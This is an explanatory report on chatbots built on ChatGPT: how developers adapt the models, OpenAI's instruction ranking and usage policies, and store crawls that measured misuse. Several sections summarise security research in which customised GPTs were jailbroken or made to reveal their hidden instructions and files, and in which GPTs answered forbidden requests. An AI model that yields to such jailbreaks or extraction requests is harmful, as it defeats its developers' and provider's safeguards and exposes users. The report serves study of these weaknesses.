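# Custom chatbots built on ChatGPT and how well their usage restrictions hold

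## How a chatbot is built on ChatGPT, and what is meant to limit it

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text they receive. OpenAI lets outsiders build on these models without training their own. A teacher can turn ChatGPT into a tutor for a single course, a shop can put a sales assistant on its website, and a toy company can make a talking doll. OpenAI restricts these chatbots with written rules that forbid some uses. It also trains its models to refuse some requests, and it can block a chatbot or close the account behind it. It is unclear how well these restrictions hold, because outsiders decide what each chatbot is for.

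In this report, the provider is OpenAI, which trains the model and runs it on its own computers. A developer is a person or firm that builds a chatbot on the provider's model, and a user is a person who talks to the finished chatbot. The base model is the model as the developer receives it, before any customisation.

### Four ways to adapt a model

The simplest way to build a chatbot on ChatGPT is to write a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the model reads before each conversation. The prompt might tell the model to act as a patient algebra tutor who never gives the answer outright. The model itself doesn't change, so another developer can turn the same model into a cooking assistant by writing a different prompt.

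Instructions alone don't give the model new information or let it do anything outside the chat, so many developers add files and tools. They have usually done this with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a developer configures inside ChatGPT itself. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, a developer can attach up to 20 reference files of up to 512 MB each and switch on built-in tools such as web search, image generation and a tool that runs code. The developer can also define actions, which connect the custom GPT to an outside service so that it can look up information, such as train times, or start a task there. The basic set-up requires no programming, which OpenAI promoted in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPTs*. It can still take time. In VentureBeat's *How to use OpenAI's new ChatGPT builder*, the tester spent about an hour and a half getting a GPT to answer public-relations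 emails acceptably.

To offer a chatbot outside ChatGPT, a developer uses the API, a paid interface through which the developer's own software sends requests to the model and receives text back. OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* describes GPTs as no-code assistants for use inside ChatGPT, and API assistants as working inside a website or service elsewhere. OpenAI runs the chat window of a custom GPT, and the developer cannot see individual conversations. In an API product, messages pass through the developer's software, so the developer can log, filter or rewrite them before the user sees anything. The user may have no sign that the product uses an OpenAI model.

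In fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of the output they want, and further training on those examples changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. This can also make the model less likely to refuse certain requests. The developer does not get a copy of the fine-tuned version, which OpenAI hosts and can switch off. *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (Blanco, 2026), a post on the blog of the hosting firm Donweb, reports from OpenAI's documentation that several models are due to be shut down on 11 December 2026 and that their fine-tuned versions will go offline on the same schedule.

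Developers often combine these methods. For example, a commercial product may call a fine-tuned model through the API and give it a long system prompt and a dozen tools.

### One message through a custom GPT

Users can't see most of what happens inside a custom GPT. Shen, Shen and colleagues captured both hidden and visible messages in *GPTRACKER*, a study that measured misuse in OpenAI's marketplace for custom GPTs. They use the example of a user who asks about the weather.

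1. A system message opens the conversation and sets the GPT up. It carries the developer's instructions and any attachments. The developer writes the instructions and chooses the files, and in a public GPT users cannot open these settings.
2. The user asks how the weather is. The developer has little say here, apart from the example questions that appear on the GPT's opening screen. The developer can recommend a model, but a user with access to other models can switch.
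3. The model interprets the question and calls a weather service, using a function that the developer has made available. The developer decides beforehand which services the GPT can reach; the model decides whether this question calls for one. Depending on the set-up, ChatGPT may ask the user's permission before it sends anything out.
4. The weather service returns a piece of structured data, a temperature of 15 °C. Whoever runs the service controls what comes back. That may be the developer or a third party.
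5. The model turns the data into a readable sentence and shows it to the user. The developer influences the wording only through the instructions from the start of the conversation.

In the fourth step, text that no OpenAI model wrote enters the conversation. Training can shape how the model calls an outside service and what it does with the reply, but not the service itself. OpenAI also warns users that it does not audit or control how these services use or store the data they receive.

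The underlying model can also change without the developer doing anything. When OpenAI retires a model from ChatGPT, it moves the GPTs that relied on it to a similar current one, as it did in February 2026 when it withdrew GPT-4o and several others. A custom GPT that researchers tested in 2024 may answer differently today even if its name and instructions are the same, so any finding about how such a chatbot behaves describes it only at the time of testing.

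### The layers of restriction

Refusal training is the layer closest to the model. OpenAI trains its models on examples and feedback so that they decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a bomb. Every custom GPT and every API product inherits this training from the underlying model. But refusal is a learned tendency, and a model that declines a request in one wording may grant it in another. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its safeguards should prevent.

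Filters are separate from the model. They are usually smaller programs that classify its inputs or outputs, and they can block a message or flag it. OpenAI can run filters on its own service. It also gives developers moderation tools, according to its *Usage policies* (2026), but a developer with an API product has to add those tools and decide what to do with flagged messages.

A custom GPT receives instructions from several parties, and these can conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how it wants its models to behave, gives each rule and instruction a level of authority, and the higher level should win. The LessWrong essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the levels in the early 2025 version, from highest to lowest: platform (OpenAI), developer, user, and guideline, which is the weakest kind of default. Within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and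 after that, later instructions override earlier ones. Untrusted data, which would include the reply from the weather service, has no authority by default, so the model should use it as information and ignore any commands in it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* illustrates the ranking with two requests. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the safety rule outranks the request. If a user asks the chatbot to roast them, the request generally outranks a weaker default against abuse. OpenAI keeps the list of hard rules fairly short and leaves the rest adjustable to give developers room. The hard rules sit at the "root" and "system" levels. Despite its name, a developer's system prompt ranks below the system level.

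In principle, a developer can change a chatbot's manner, narrow its subject and loosen many of its defaults, but no wording in a system prompt should unlock a hard rule. Whether the model behaves that way depends on how well it has learned the ranking. OpenAI concedes in its *Model Spec* (2025) that not every risk "can be mitigated through model behavior alone". The LessWrong essay is broadly favourable, but it complains that many of the document's examples are easy cases with obvious answers, when borderline cases would be more informative. A chatbot with a plausible but ambiguous purpose is one such borderline case.

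The usage policy covers much more than the hard rules. It is OpenAI's written list of what developers and users may not do, and OpenAI's *Business terms* make it part of the contract with business customers. Among other things, the version in force since 20 November 2026 bans weapons development, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. It also bans real-money gambling, academic dishonesty, political campaigning, and tools that give tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The policy forbids circumventing OpenAI's safeguards and carrying out "unsolicited safety testing", a phrase broad enough to cover some of the outside research on which knowledge of these chatbots depends.

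A model cannot enforce most of this list by itself, because whether a text breaks the policy can depend on its purpose, which the model may never be given. The same essay could be written for a blog or for a student to hand in as their own, and a paragraph praising a bus scheme breaks the policy only when a candidate prints it on a leaflet. OpenAI therefore needs people or programs to check the product as well as the output.

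For custom GPTs, some of that scrutiny comes before publication. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, the company may run an automatic check against its sharing and policy requirements before a developer can share a GPT widely or list it in the GPT Store, OpenAI's marketplace. The developer may have to verify a name through billing details or prove ownership of a web domain, and every public action needs a link to a privacy policy. If OpenAI blocks publication, the developer can still use the GPT privately, revise it and try again, or appeal where an appeal is available. OpenAI also relies on human reviewers and user reports, as Shen and colleagues describe.

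No general check of this kind applies to products that use the API. The 2026 policy introduces an explicit approval requirement for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but this requirement does not cover ordinary applications that use a model to power their features.

OpenAI can suspend the accounts of people who break or circumvent its rules, and it accepts appeals from those who think it has made a mistake. Suspension is the only limit that applies to the developer rather than the chatbot, and it happens only after someone has noticed a violation. Organisations can add their own limits within a workspace, the ChatGPT environment shared by a firm or university. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, they can block members from using GPTs made elsewhere. Workspace owners can also restrict the actions of GPTs built there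 to web domains they have approved. These settings protect only the organisation's own members and do not restrict the same GPT outside the workspace.

### Three meanings of "bypassing"

People say that a chatbot "bypasses" OpenAI's restrictions when they mean quite different things, and the difference decides which evidence is relevant.

One kind of violation is a product that the usage policy forbids, such as a GPT that writes students' coursework. The model complies because each request is for an ordinary essay. The GPT breaks only the usage policy, without any safeguard in the model failing, and building it takes no more skill than building a permitted one.

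Another is the forbidden answer. A developer configures the model, or a user writes a jailbreak, so that it produces something its training, its filters or the instruction ranking should have stopped. Most people picture this when they hear the word, and it is a failure of the model or of the filters around it.

The last is evasion of enforcement, in which a developer gets a prohibited GPT past the check before publication, replaces one that was removed, or returns after a suspension. This is a failure of OpenAI's oversight of the people who use its model, and the model itself may be working exactly as OpenAI intends.

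One chatbot can do all of these, but success at one is little evidence of success at the others. A marketplace full of homework-writing GPTs would not show that the model gives instructions for weapons, and even a model that never gave a forbidden answer would not prevent products whose individual requests all look innocent. Researchers also measure these problems differently, so a percentage from one kind of study cannot be substituted for a percentage from another. They can often identify a forbidden product from its name and description, but to find forbidden answers they have to question the chatbot and judge its replies, and to detect evasion they have to watch the same developers or listings over time.

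### Why a violation is not the same as a harm

A policy violation is an output or a product that breaks the usage policy, whether or not it harms anyone. For example, a GPT that drafts leaflets for a candidate in a village election violates the ban on political campaigning, even though it probably harms no one. Conversely, a permitted cooking assistant that gets a fact about food safety wrong could make someone ill without its developer breaking the policy.

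Whether an application violates OpenAI's rules also depends on the date and the developer. In February 2021 OpenAI told developers that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not permissible, but the present list has no such rule. The company reserves the right to grant particular partners exceptions for prohibited uses, so it can authorise one developer to build an application that it forbids to others.

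Researchers have to decide what counts as a violation before they can count any. Shen and colleagues took eleven forbidden scenarios, from malware to political lobbying, from OpenAI's terms and earlier research. They left out legal, financial and health advice because OpenAI's guidance on those subjects had become unclear and they feared false positives. This cautious choice means their count would miss a GPT posing as a doctor unless it also fell under another scenario. A count of violations measures compliance with a particular list. Estimating harm would also require knowing how many people used the chatbot and what its answers led them to do, which a store listing does not show.

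### From the GPT-3 API to the GPT Store

OpenAI opened its first API in June 2020 to give outside developers access to its language model GPT-3, and in the early years it paid close attention to what they built. According to the changelog of its usage policies, the company added case-by-case requirements for different kinds of application in March 2021 and reorganised the rules under the heading "App Review" in March 2022. It relaxed the rules later that year. From 25 October, developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

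ChatGPT appeared three weeks later. By March 2023, when OpenAI offered the model behind it through the API, the company had switched from mainly approving API products before launch to mainly monitoring them afterward. This probably affected OpenAI's control over those products more than any later change in the policy's wording, because the company no longer learned about each product by approving it and had to find out what existed.

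Custom GPTs followed in November 2023 and brought back a form of advance checking. At the launch, OpenAI said it had systems for reviewing them against its policies, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT Plus subscribers can now make their own customizable chatbots* listed fraud, hateful content and adult themes among the things OpenAI wanted to keep out. The GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024. OpenAI said people had created more than three million GPTs by then. That figure is not the size of the store, which lists only GPTs that their developers publish.

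On the day the store opened, OpenAI also revised its usage policies to give more guidance for specific services. In October 2025 it replaced those policies with a single set of rules for all its products. In December 2025 it began accepting submissions of apps, which connect ChatGPT to outside services and run inside the chat.

### The retirement of custom GPTs

OpenAI is now phasing out custom GPTs. It first stopped people with personal accounts, including paying subscribers, from creating or publishing new ones. This rule was in place by 18 August 2026, when a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quoted it from the company's help pages. Owners of existing GPTs could still use them, and edit them if their subscription allowed it.

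OpenAI announced the plan for full retirement on 11 September 2026 in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). It ended the creation of new GPTs in affected Enterprise workspaces, which are accounts for large organisations, on 26 October 2026. An earlier timetable, reproduced on the blog of Pickaxe, a seller of chatbot-building tools, gave 25 September for this step, so OpenAI seems to have delayed it by a month. OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement for 11 December 2026. The transition covers all ChatGPT plans, though the arrangements differ between them. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the timetable for a public GPT made in an affected Enterprise workspace depends on where its creator built it, whatever plan the user has.

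OpenAI's help pages of November 2026 list a later retirement date, 11 February 2027, for workspaces that have an approved deferral or are under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Blanco, writing on 2 December, gives 28 February 2027 for the same groups and attributes the retirement schedule to OpenAI's FAQ. The later date may reflect a further postponement, since OpenAI had warned that its dates could change. However, no OpenAI page available in early December confirms it, and 11 February remains the better-supported date.

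The replacement is the plugin, a package of reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps that a user brings into an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. The word referred to an earlier feature when OpenAI's developer forum opened a category for ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the Italian business newspaper, the new design separates parts that a custom GPT kept together. The developer's instructions become a "skill", which describes how to do a job. The app supplies data and actions, and ChatGPT handles the conversation and chooses the model. A firm with a hundred GPTs that query the same customer database would no longer have to set up that connection a hundred times.

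Migrating a GPT to a plugin carries over its instructions and files, but OpenAI warns that the plugin may behave differently. Custom actions often do not transfer, so developers have to rebuild them with supported connectors or with servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside tools. After migration, the original GPT becomes read-only until its retirement date, and its users do not automatically gain access to the plugin.

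Developers can distribute a plugin in two ways, according to enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026), a Peruvian news report on OpenAI's notice to users. They can submit it to OpenAI, which reviews it and, if it is accepted, lists it in a public directory. They can also download it as a ZIP file and share it with other people, who load it into ChatGPT themselves. It is not yet clear whether this makes plugins easier or harder to police than the GPT Store. Developers can still use the API to build a chatbot outside ChatGPT, without a plugin or a store listing.

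## What crawls of the GPT Store found

The GPT Store was easier to study than products built on the API, which nobody outside OpenAI can count because they appear in no public list. Each GPT in the store had a public page with a name, a description and usually a few example questions, known as conversation starters. Researchers collected these pages in bulk before OpenAI began to retire custom GPTs.

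### Early inspections by reporters

Journalists were the first to examine the store. Virtual girlfriends seemed to have flooded it within a week of its opening in January 2024, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new AI store is struggling to keep a lid on all the AI girlfriends*, although OpenAI's rules expressly excluded GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". The technology site TechCrunch made a broader inspection that March. It found GPTs that claimed to jailbreak ChatGPT, a few of which did get past OpenAI's safeguards at the time, according to *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. A tool for disguising machine-written text ranked second in the store's Writing category. Other GPTs posed as trademarked characters or as living people such as Elon Musk, often as obvious satire.

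OpenAI responded to several of these reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI GPT Store has a problem with political chatbots and spam* (2024) noted in an update of 24 March that political chatbots were still available, and quoted OpenAI as saying it had introduced "a new review system" with human and automated checks. Gizmodo found GPTs that carried a disclaimer but still advertised "expert" advice, including one on medical insurance claims in Texas. When Gizmodo asked OpenAI about the GPTs it had found, a spokesperson said the company had taken action against those that broke its policies.

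These inspections showed that forbidden GPTs existed and were easy to find, but could not show how common they were, because a reporter who searches only for forbidden GPTs sees almost nothing of the rest of the store.

### How GPTracker identified forbidden GPTs

Shen and colleagues built GPTracker to supply the missing total number of GPTs. The store's front page displayed only around 200, and OpenAI published no complete list, so the researchers searched for each of the 10,000 most common English words and saved the listings that came back. They did this every two weeks, 16 times between 26 March and 23 October 2024. When a GPT no longer appeared in the search results, the program visited its address to check whether it still existed. The collection grew from 511,479 GPTs in the first round to 755,297 in the last.

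There were too many listings to read by hand, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to make the first selection. They gave it each GPT's name, description and conversation starters, along with the list of eleven forbidden scenarios, and it returned a risk score between 0 and 1 for each scenario. They ran every query three times and averaged the scores. Simpler methods had failed. Measuring how closely a listing's wording resembled the description of a forbidden scenario worked no better than chance, because harmless and harmful tools can have similar descriptions. For example, a tool that detects fake news is described in nearly the same words as one that generates it.

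To choose a cut-off, two of the researchers labelled 459 GPTs by hand, all with scores of 0.5 or more. They agreed on 82% and settled the rest by discussion. At a cut-off of 0.70, precision was 0.741, so about three-quarters of the flagged GPTs were misused in the reviewers' judgement. Recall was 0.831, so about five in six of the misused GPTs in this sample were flagged. A cut-off of 0.50 would have flagged all of the misused GPTs in the sample, but half of the GPTs it flagged would not have been misused.

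In the full collection, 3,166 GPTs passed the 0.70 threshold. Two researchers also read these listings and kept a GPT only if both judged it misused, which left 2,051, or 65%. The share in the test was higher, at 74%, probably because the test sample drew almost evenly from each band of scores and the final rule required both reviewers to agree.

They found no GPT that fell under child sexual abuse. The table shows how many fell under each of the other ten scenarios. The numbers add up to 2,277, which counts a GPT more than once if it fell under several scenarios. The last two columns give the share of conversation starters that the GPTs answered when Shen and colleagues submitted them.

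| Scenario | GPTs | What it covers | Answered without tools | Answered with built-in tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | any unlawful purpose, including hacking | 77% | 82% |
| Fraud | 544 | scams, plagiarism, academic dishonesty, fake reviews | 59% | 72% |
| Economic harm | 338 | gambling, payday lending, multi-level marketing | 77% | 92% |
| Pornography | 174 | sexual content, erotic chat | 78% | 79% |
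| Physical harm | 156 | weapons, warfare, self-harm | 73% | 76% |
| Malware | 148 | code meant to damage or break into computers | 84% | 90% |
| Hate speech | 123 | hateful, harassing or violent content | 46% | 47% |
| Privacy violation | 50 | covert tracking, unlawful disclosure of personal data | 58% | 67% |
| Political lobbying | 26 | campaign material, advocacy chatbots | 82% | 81% |
| Government decisions | 8 | law enforcement, migration and asylum | 94% | no data |

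The scenario names sound more serious than many of the products they cover. The most characteristic words in the listings under economic harm are about sports betting, and those in the listings under fraud are about evading AI-text detectors. OpenAI's policy forbids both, but a betting adviser counts as much toward the total as a malware generator.

### Why 0.27% is a floor

The 2,051 GPTs found to break OpenAI's rules were 0.27% of the 755,297 crawled, or about one in 370. The true share was almost certainly higher.

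GPTracker could miss malicious GPTs, mainly because outsiders could not read the system prompts. It used only what developers put on the public page, so a GPT with an innocent description and harmful instructions would count as normal. In *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) extracted the hidden instructions of 22,961 GPTs from OpenAI's store and flagged 3.19% as malicious in intent, nearly twelve times GPTracker's share.

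That figure rests on a much looser definition. Hou and colleagues flagged an app if its instructions contained at least two words from a dictionary of toxic terms and also received a high enough total score from a language model across 14 kinds of toxic content. The dictionary's most frequent hits include "love", "fight" and "power", so a war game or a tool for writing romances could easily qualify, and people did not review every flagged app. The 3.19% makes it plausible that hidden misuse exceeds declared misuse, but it is a poor estimate of how much hidden misuse there is.

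The counting rules also lowered GPTracker's number. Shen and colleagues left out professional advice and every GPT on which the two reviewers disagreed. The reviewers typically disagreed about GPTs with a menacing name but harmless conversation starters, GPTs named after notorious criminals, and security tools that could help attackers or defenders. They disagreed on about 14% of cases, and including all of those would raise the share only to about a third of one percent.

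The GPTs below the 0.70 threshold are a bigger source of uncertainty. The researchers checked a random 120 of them and found none misused, though a search for the word "jailbreak" then turned up four. At the usual 95% confidence, zero in 120 is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.5%, which would be nearly 19,000 GPTs in a collection of this size. The sample therefore cannot rule out that the model missed a larger number of openly misused GPTs than it found.

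The crawl also reached only about a quarter of the three million GPTs that OpenAI said existed. The count of 2,051 is therefore a minimum, but the share of all GPTs that break the rules could be higher or lower than the crawl found. Many of the missing GPTs were private, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether developers break the rules more often when their GPTs aren't publicly listed.

Even after a generous correction for all this, the share would be far below the 58.7% violation rate discussed in the next section. Other researchers obtained that rate by questioning a much smaller sample of GPTs.

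### Who built them, and how much people used them

The 2,051 GPTs came from 1,634 developers, 92% of whom made only one. The other 125 developers made about a quarter of the total. One of them created 97 GPTs in four hours on the day after the store opened, all for getting text past AI detectors. Developers of misused GPTs were slightly more likely than ordinary developers to link a social media account to their profile. For LinkedIn, the figures were 7.8% and 5.5%. Those who linked an account probably didn't expect serious trouble, and some may not have known they were breaking a rule.

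Shen and colleagues recommend a reputation system that flags developers who repeatedly misuse the platform. Such a system would be of limited use to OpenAI, because nine in ten of the offending developers in the study's data were not repeat offenders.

Misused GPTs averaged 361 interactions each, but one of the 2,051 accounted for roughly two-fifths of the total. It was advertised as making machine-written text undetectable, ranked 18th worldwide in the Writing category and had about 300,000 interactions. Without it, the average falls to about 215. Two-thirds of misused GPTs had no reviews.

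### Whether they delivered what they advertised

A GPT may refuse to do what its listing advertises, so Shen and colleagues tested the 1,314 misused GPTs that had conversation starters. They held 4,579 conversations and used language models to judge whether each reply answered the question and how harmful it was. Most GPTs replied without using any tool. In these conversations, the answer rate ranged from 46% for hate speech to 94% for government decisions.

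In some scenarios, GPTs that called an outside service answered more often than GPTs without tools. In the illegal activity scenario, they answered every time, compared with 77% for GPTs without tools, a gap of 22.81 percentage points that the paper highlights in its abstract. In the pornography scenario, they also answered every time, compared with 78%. The model may have just passed on what the service returned. In one case, the sexual material came from a retailer's catalogue, so the model did not have to write any of it.

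But the evidence for this effect is limited. Only 49 conversations, involving 22 GPTs, used an outside service alone. In the economic harm scenario, the answer rate was lower with such a service (64%) than without (77%), which the researchers attributed mainly to failed connections. In the illegal activity scenario, answers from GPTs with an outside service scored slightly lower for harmfulness. The evidence for OpenAI's built-in tools, such as web search, is stronger. It comes from 1,160 conversations, and the answer rate was higher with these tools than without tools in eight of the nine scenarios where a comparison is possible.

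Neither result measures how often customisation defeated the model's refusal training, because ordinary ChatGPT might well answer many of the same starters, such as a question about betting odds. Shen and colleagues describe a direct comparison for only one GPT, whose hidden instructions contained a known jailbreak. It answered a question about crossing borders illegally that the standard GPT-4o declined. The answer rates are good evidence that many of the forbidden products worked, but researchers have to put the same questions to customised and uncustomised models to learn how the safeguards behave.

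### Dangerous links on ordinary-looking pages

A GPT can put users at risk even if its answers are harmless. Developers may display a web domain they own on a GPT's page, and some used the page to lure users to their website. Shen and colleagues extracted 26,275 domains from the listings and checked them with VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 92 security vendors. They classified a domain as malicious if at least four vendors did.

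By this standard, 50 domains were malicious. They belonged to 50 developers and appeared on 446 GPTs. Vendors had labelled 33 of the domains as phishing (tricking people into giving away personal details), 28 as malware and two as spam; some had several labels. Most of the GPTs looked like legitimate services, and some developers hid the link's final destination. Users had interacted 139,435 times with the GPTs connected to just one of these websites, but it is unknown how many users followed the link.

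Hou and colleagues are more sceptical about domains as a warning sign. They found 677 suspect domains among app developers. Those developers had published 4,264 apps, but only 106 of the apps were malicious by Hou and colleagues' own broad measure. Part of the difference is that they required flags from fewer than four vendors to treat a domain as suspect. The findings are compatible in any case, since a legitimate coding assistant can link to a dangerous site. Counting all of the 446 GPTs as misused would raise the overall share from 0.27% to at most 0.33%.

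### Removals, and what they imply about review before publication

On 11 September 2024, Shen and colleagues gave OpenAI a list of 1,804 misused GPTs. By the next crawl, two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, and more disappeared in the following rounds. There is little doubt that OpenAI acted on the list, because this was the largest wave of removals of misused GPTs in the study and it came so soon after the report. The removals alone would be weaker evidence, since GPTs disappear for many reasons. In a five-month crawl of six app stores, Hou and colleagues saw 5,462 removals and attributed only 132 to likely policy violations. On 12 November, Shen and colleagues reported the other 247 misused GPTs they had identified, which brought the total to 2,051. They write that OpenAI took down "thousands" of misused GPTs, which is more than their figures support.

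At least five developers created a new misused GPT after an earlier one had been taken down. One did so within days, under almost the same name. The researchers could only match GPTs from the same account, so they would have missed anyone who returned under a different account.

Many of the reported GPTs had been in the store for months. Some dated from before March 2024, when OpenAI mentioned its new review system, but developers were still adding misused GPTs in October. All of them had passed whatever check OpenAI applied, even though their developers had stated the forbidden purpose in the name, the description or the starters. A small, inexpensive model picked out these listings. Human reviewers could also have handled the workload, since the 3,166 candidates were published over about a year, or roughly nine a day. OpenAI would have needed those reviewers, because the manual check found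 that about a third of the candidates were false alarms. Some of these were tools for detecting scams, and others were games or fiction.

Crawls can't show what proportion of forbidden GPTs got past OpenAI's check, because they don't include the ones it blocked. If OpenAI blocked 20,000 in the same period that 2,051 got through, the check caught about 91% of them, but if it blocked only 200, the check caught about 9%. One comparison suggests that the check had some effect. Hou and colleagues flagged 54% of the apps they examined on FlowGPT, a rival marketplace with less detailed rules, compared with 3.19% for OpenAI's store by the same measure. However, FlowGPT may attract different developers, and its apps were included in the analysis mostly because their developers had chosen to publish the instructions.

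Even a better check of listings would miss developers who leave their purpose out of them. To catch these, Shen and colleagues recommend that OpenAI ask suspicious GPTs a set of forbidden questions and see whether they comply more readily than the original model. The researchers could not do this for the whole store. OpenAI limited their accounts to 40 messages every three hours, a limit that does not bind OpenAI itself, and they estimated that sending one message to every GPT would take at least four years.

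### A second large crawl

Another group published two studies of the store under the same title, *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*. In the earlier one, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 1,000 GPTs, chosen largely for their ability to run code, analyse data or handle files. They manually identified eight that offered forbidden services, including virtual girlfriends, gambling aids and a GPT that writes academic papers. That is three times GPTracker's share, but the difference means little because the number is so small and the sample was chosen for risky features.

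For the enlarged version, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 722,349 GPTs by 292,403 developers in January 2025. They took links from third-party directories and then used the names of the GPTs as search terms. This collection is almost as large as GPTracker's, although the method was quite different, so both groups may have come close to covering the public part of the store. That would mean that most of the missing GPTs were private or no longer existed. This is only a guess, because we don't know how far the two collections overlap.

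The second crawl confirms how unevenly people used the store. About 90% of GPTs had fewer than 100 conversations, and less than 0.1% had more than 100,000. One developer's 9,401 GPTs had some 42,000 conversations in total, while another developer's 26 GPTs had 48 million. The GPTs in the store's named categories had around 424 million conversations in total. The misused GPTs in GPTracker received about 0.2% of that number, though this comparison is rough because the crawls were three months apart. Because use is so concentrated, OpenAI could cover a large part of it by closely reviewing the few hundred most popular GPTs. Popularity figures need some caution, however. In the 2024 version, Su and colleagues describe people who ran software to inflate a GPT's conversation count and so raise its ranking.

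Their count of policy violations is harder to use because it is unclear whether the cases come from the whole collection or from the 2,005 randomly selected GPTs that the group questioned. With the help of a language model, they report 1,659 cases of gambling, 1,573 of adult content, 279 of copyright infringement, 2,800 of political content, 1,119 related to drugs and 499 of offensive speech. These add up to 7,929. If they come from the whole collection and each is a separate GPT, they make up 1.1% of it, about four times GPTracker's share.

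The categories also seem to reflect a GPT's subject as much as any violation. The keywords for politics include "democracy" and "government", and those for drugs include "prescription", but a GPT that explains how elections work would not break OpenAI's rules. Su and colleagues checked 2,000 of the model's decisions and report that every one was correct. This is hard to believe, since the two careful reviewers in GPTracker disagreed about one time in seven on the same task.

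Su and colleagues got clearer results by sending each of the 2,005 GPTs the same scripted requests three times. They got 97% to reveal their hidden instructions, 78% to disclose their files, and 93% to comply with a jailbreak. The GPTs had little in common except that they ran on OpenAI's models, so the high jailbreak rate probably reflects a weakness in the models of early 2025 more than anything the developers did. Since almost all the GPTs revealed their instructions, anyone could have read them, including competitors who wanted to copy them.

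The group also surveyed users, receiving 41 usable responses, and interviewed seven. About half reported no major security problem. Fourteen had come across counterfeit or cloned GPTs, twelve reported a leak of personal information, and nine had encountered malicious content or advertising. These answers rely on the memories of a small group of volunteers, nearly half of them students, so they cannot establish how often these problems occur. They do suggest that users notice imitation and privacy problems, which a count of forbidden subjects leaves out almost entirely.

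### Personal data sent to outside services

A GPT with a permissible purpose can still mishandle its users' data. When a developer defines an action, they list the information, called parameters, that the model should send to the outside service. A calendar assistant's parameters might include an email address, a preferred time and a location. The model extracts these details from the user's messages and sends them to the service.

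Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, examined these lists, starting with 343,122 GPTs, some of them from an April 2024 crawl. Only 8,192 (2.4%) had an action, close to the proportion in GPTracker. They could reliably extract the parameters from 5,286 of these, which gave 44,102 parameters. They labelled 775 by hand using a scheme of 83 types of personal information, trained a classifier on the labels and applied it to the rest. They then compared the results with the privacy policies that the developers had linked.

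Carrillo and colleagues report that about 35% of the parameters allowed the GPT to share sensitive or personally identifying information, and that only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies disclosed this completely. Complete disclosure is a strict standard, since a policy that mentions the email address but omits the location would presumably fail it. The study covers what a GPT is set up to send, not what users actually disclosed or what the service did with the data afterwards. Still, Hou and colleagues had already reached a similar result with a different method. They judged that 29% of the actions they examined collected more sensitive data than they should, and they found 20 different privacy policies attached to actions with the same title, "Get weather data".

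A program can easily confirm that an action has the required link to a privacy policy, but somebody has to compare the policy with the action's parameters to learn whether it is accurate. Carrillo and colleagues found that some policies were inaccurate and others were missing altogether, so even the easy check seems to have been unreliable. They also found that developers misunderstood their own responsibilities for privacy, which is unsurprising in a marketplace that invited people with no experience of making software to publish it. Many of these breaches were therefore probably not attempts to evade the rules.

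## What happened when researchers questioned custom GPTs

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) sent forbidden requests to 782 custom GPTs. Their program found the GPTs, wrote the requests, held the conversations and evaluated the answers. It classified 58.7% of the GPTs as having broken OpenAI's usage policy at least once.

### Five plain requests to each GPT

The researchers tested three rules from the January 2024 policy, which prohibit romantic companions, compromising the privacy of others, and academic dishonesty. For each rule, the program typed five keywords into the store's search box. The keywords included "girlfriend", "relationship" and "sex" for the romantic rule, and "homework", "exam" and "research" for the academic rule. For the privacy rule, the researchers looked for cybersecurity GPTs, using words such as "hacker" and "code". The search took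 less than 25 minutes and returned 821 GPTs. Of these, 19 were excluded because they had no description and 20 because of technical failures, which left 782.

GPT-4o wrote ten requests for each GPT based on its title and description. Five were direct requests for something the rule forbids, such as help monitoring a person's online activity without their consent. The other five approached the forbidden subject indirectly. In the main study, the researchers sent only the direct requests, so their results don't depend on jailbreaks.

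The program had to use ChatGPT's web page because OpenAI offers no API for custom GPTs. A paid account could send 50 messages every three hours, so one account would need almost ten days to run the whole study. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that automating the web page broke OpenAI's terms of service. They share the automation code only with researchers whose position and aims they have verified, and publish the rest of their code.

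GPT-4o also judged the answers. OpenAI's clauses are a line long and leave a lot open to interpretation, so the researchers expanded each into a list of prohibited and permitted activities. Under the expanded academic clause, a GPT may explain a concept or improve a student's draft but may not write the assignment. Under the romantic clause, it may give general dating tips but may not simulate a date or keep telling the user "I love you". The privacy clause forbids help with spyware and phishing but allows advice on passwords and clearly labelled examples of scam emails for training. For each answer, GPT-4o received the request, the answer and the expanded clause, and returned a verdict with a short reason. A GPT passed only if all five of its answers passed.

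### Large differences between subjects

Of the 782 GPTs, 459 failed and 323 passed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones, and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones.

The romantic GPTs mostly behaved as their names suggested. Many acted as a romantic partner, and some added links to outside services that advertised similar chatbots, so their developers may have used the store to find customers for a product outside it.

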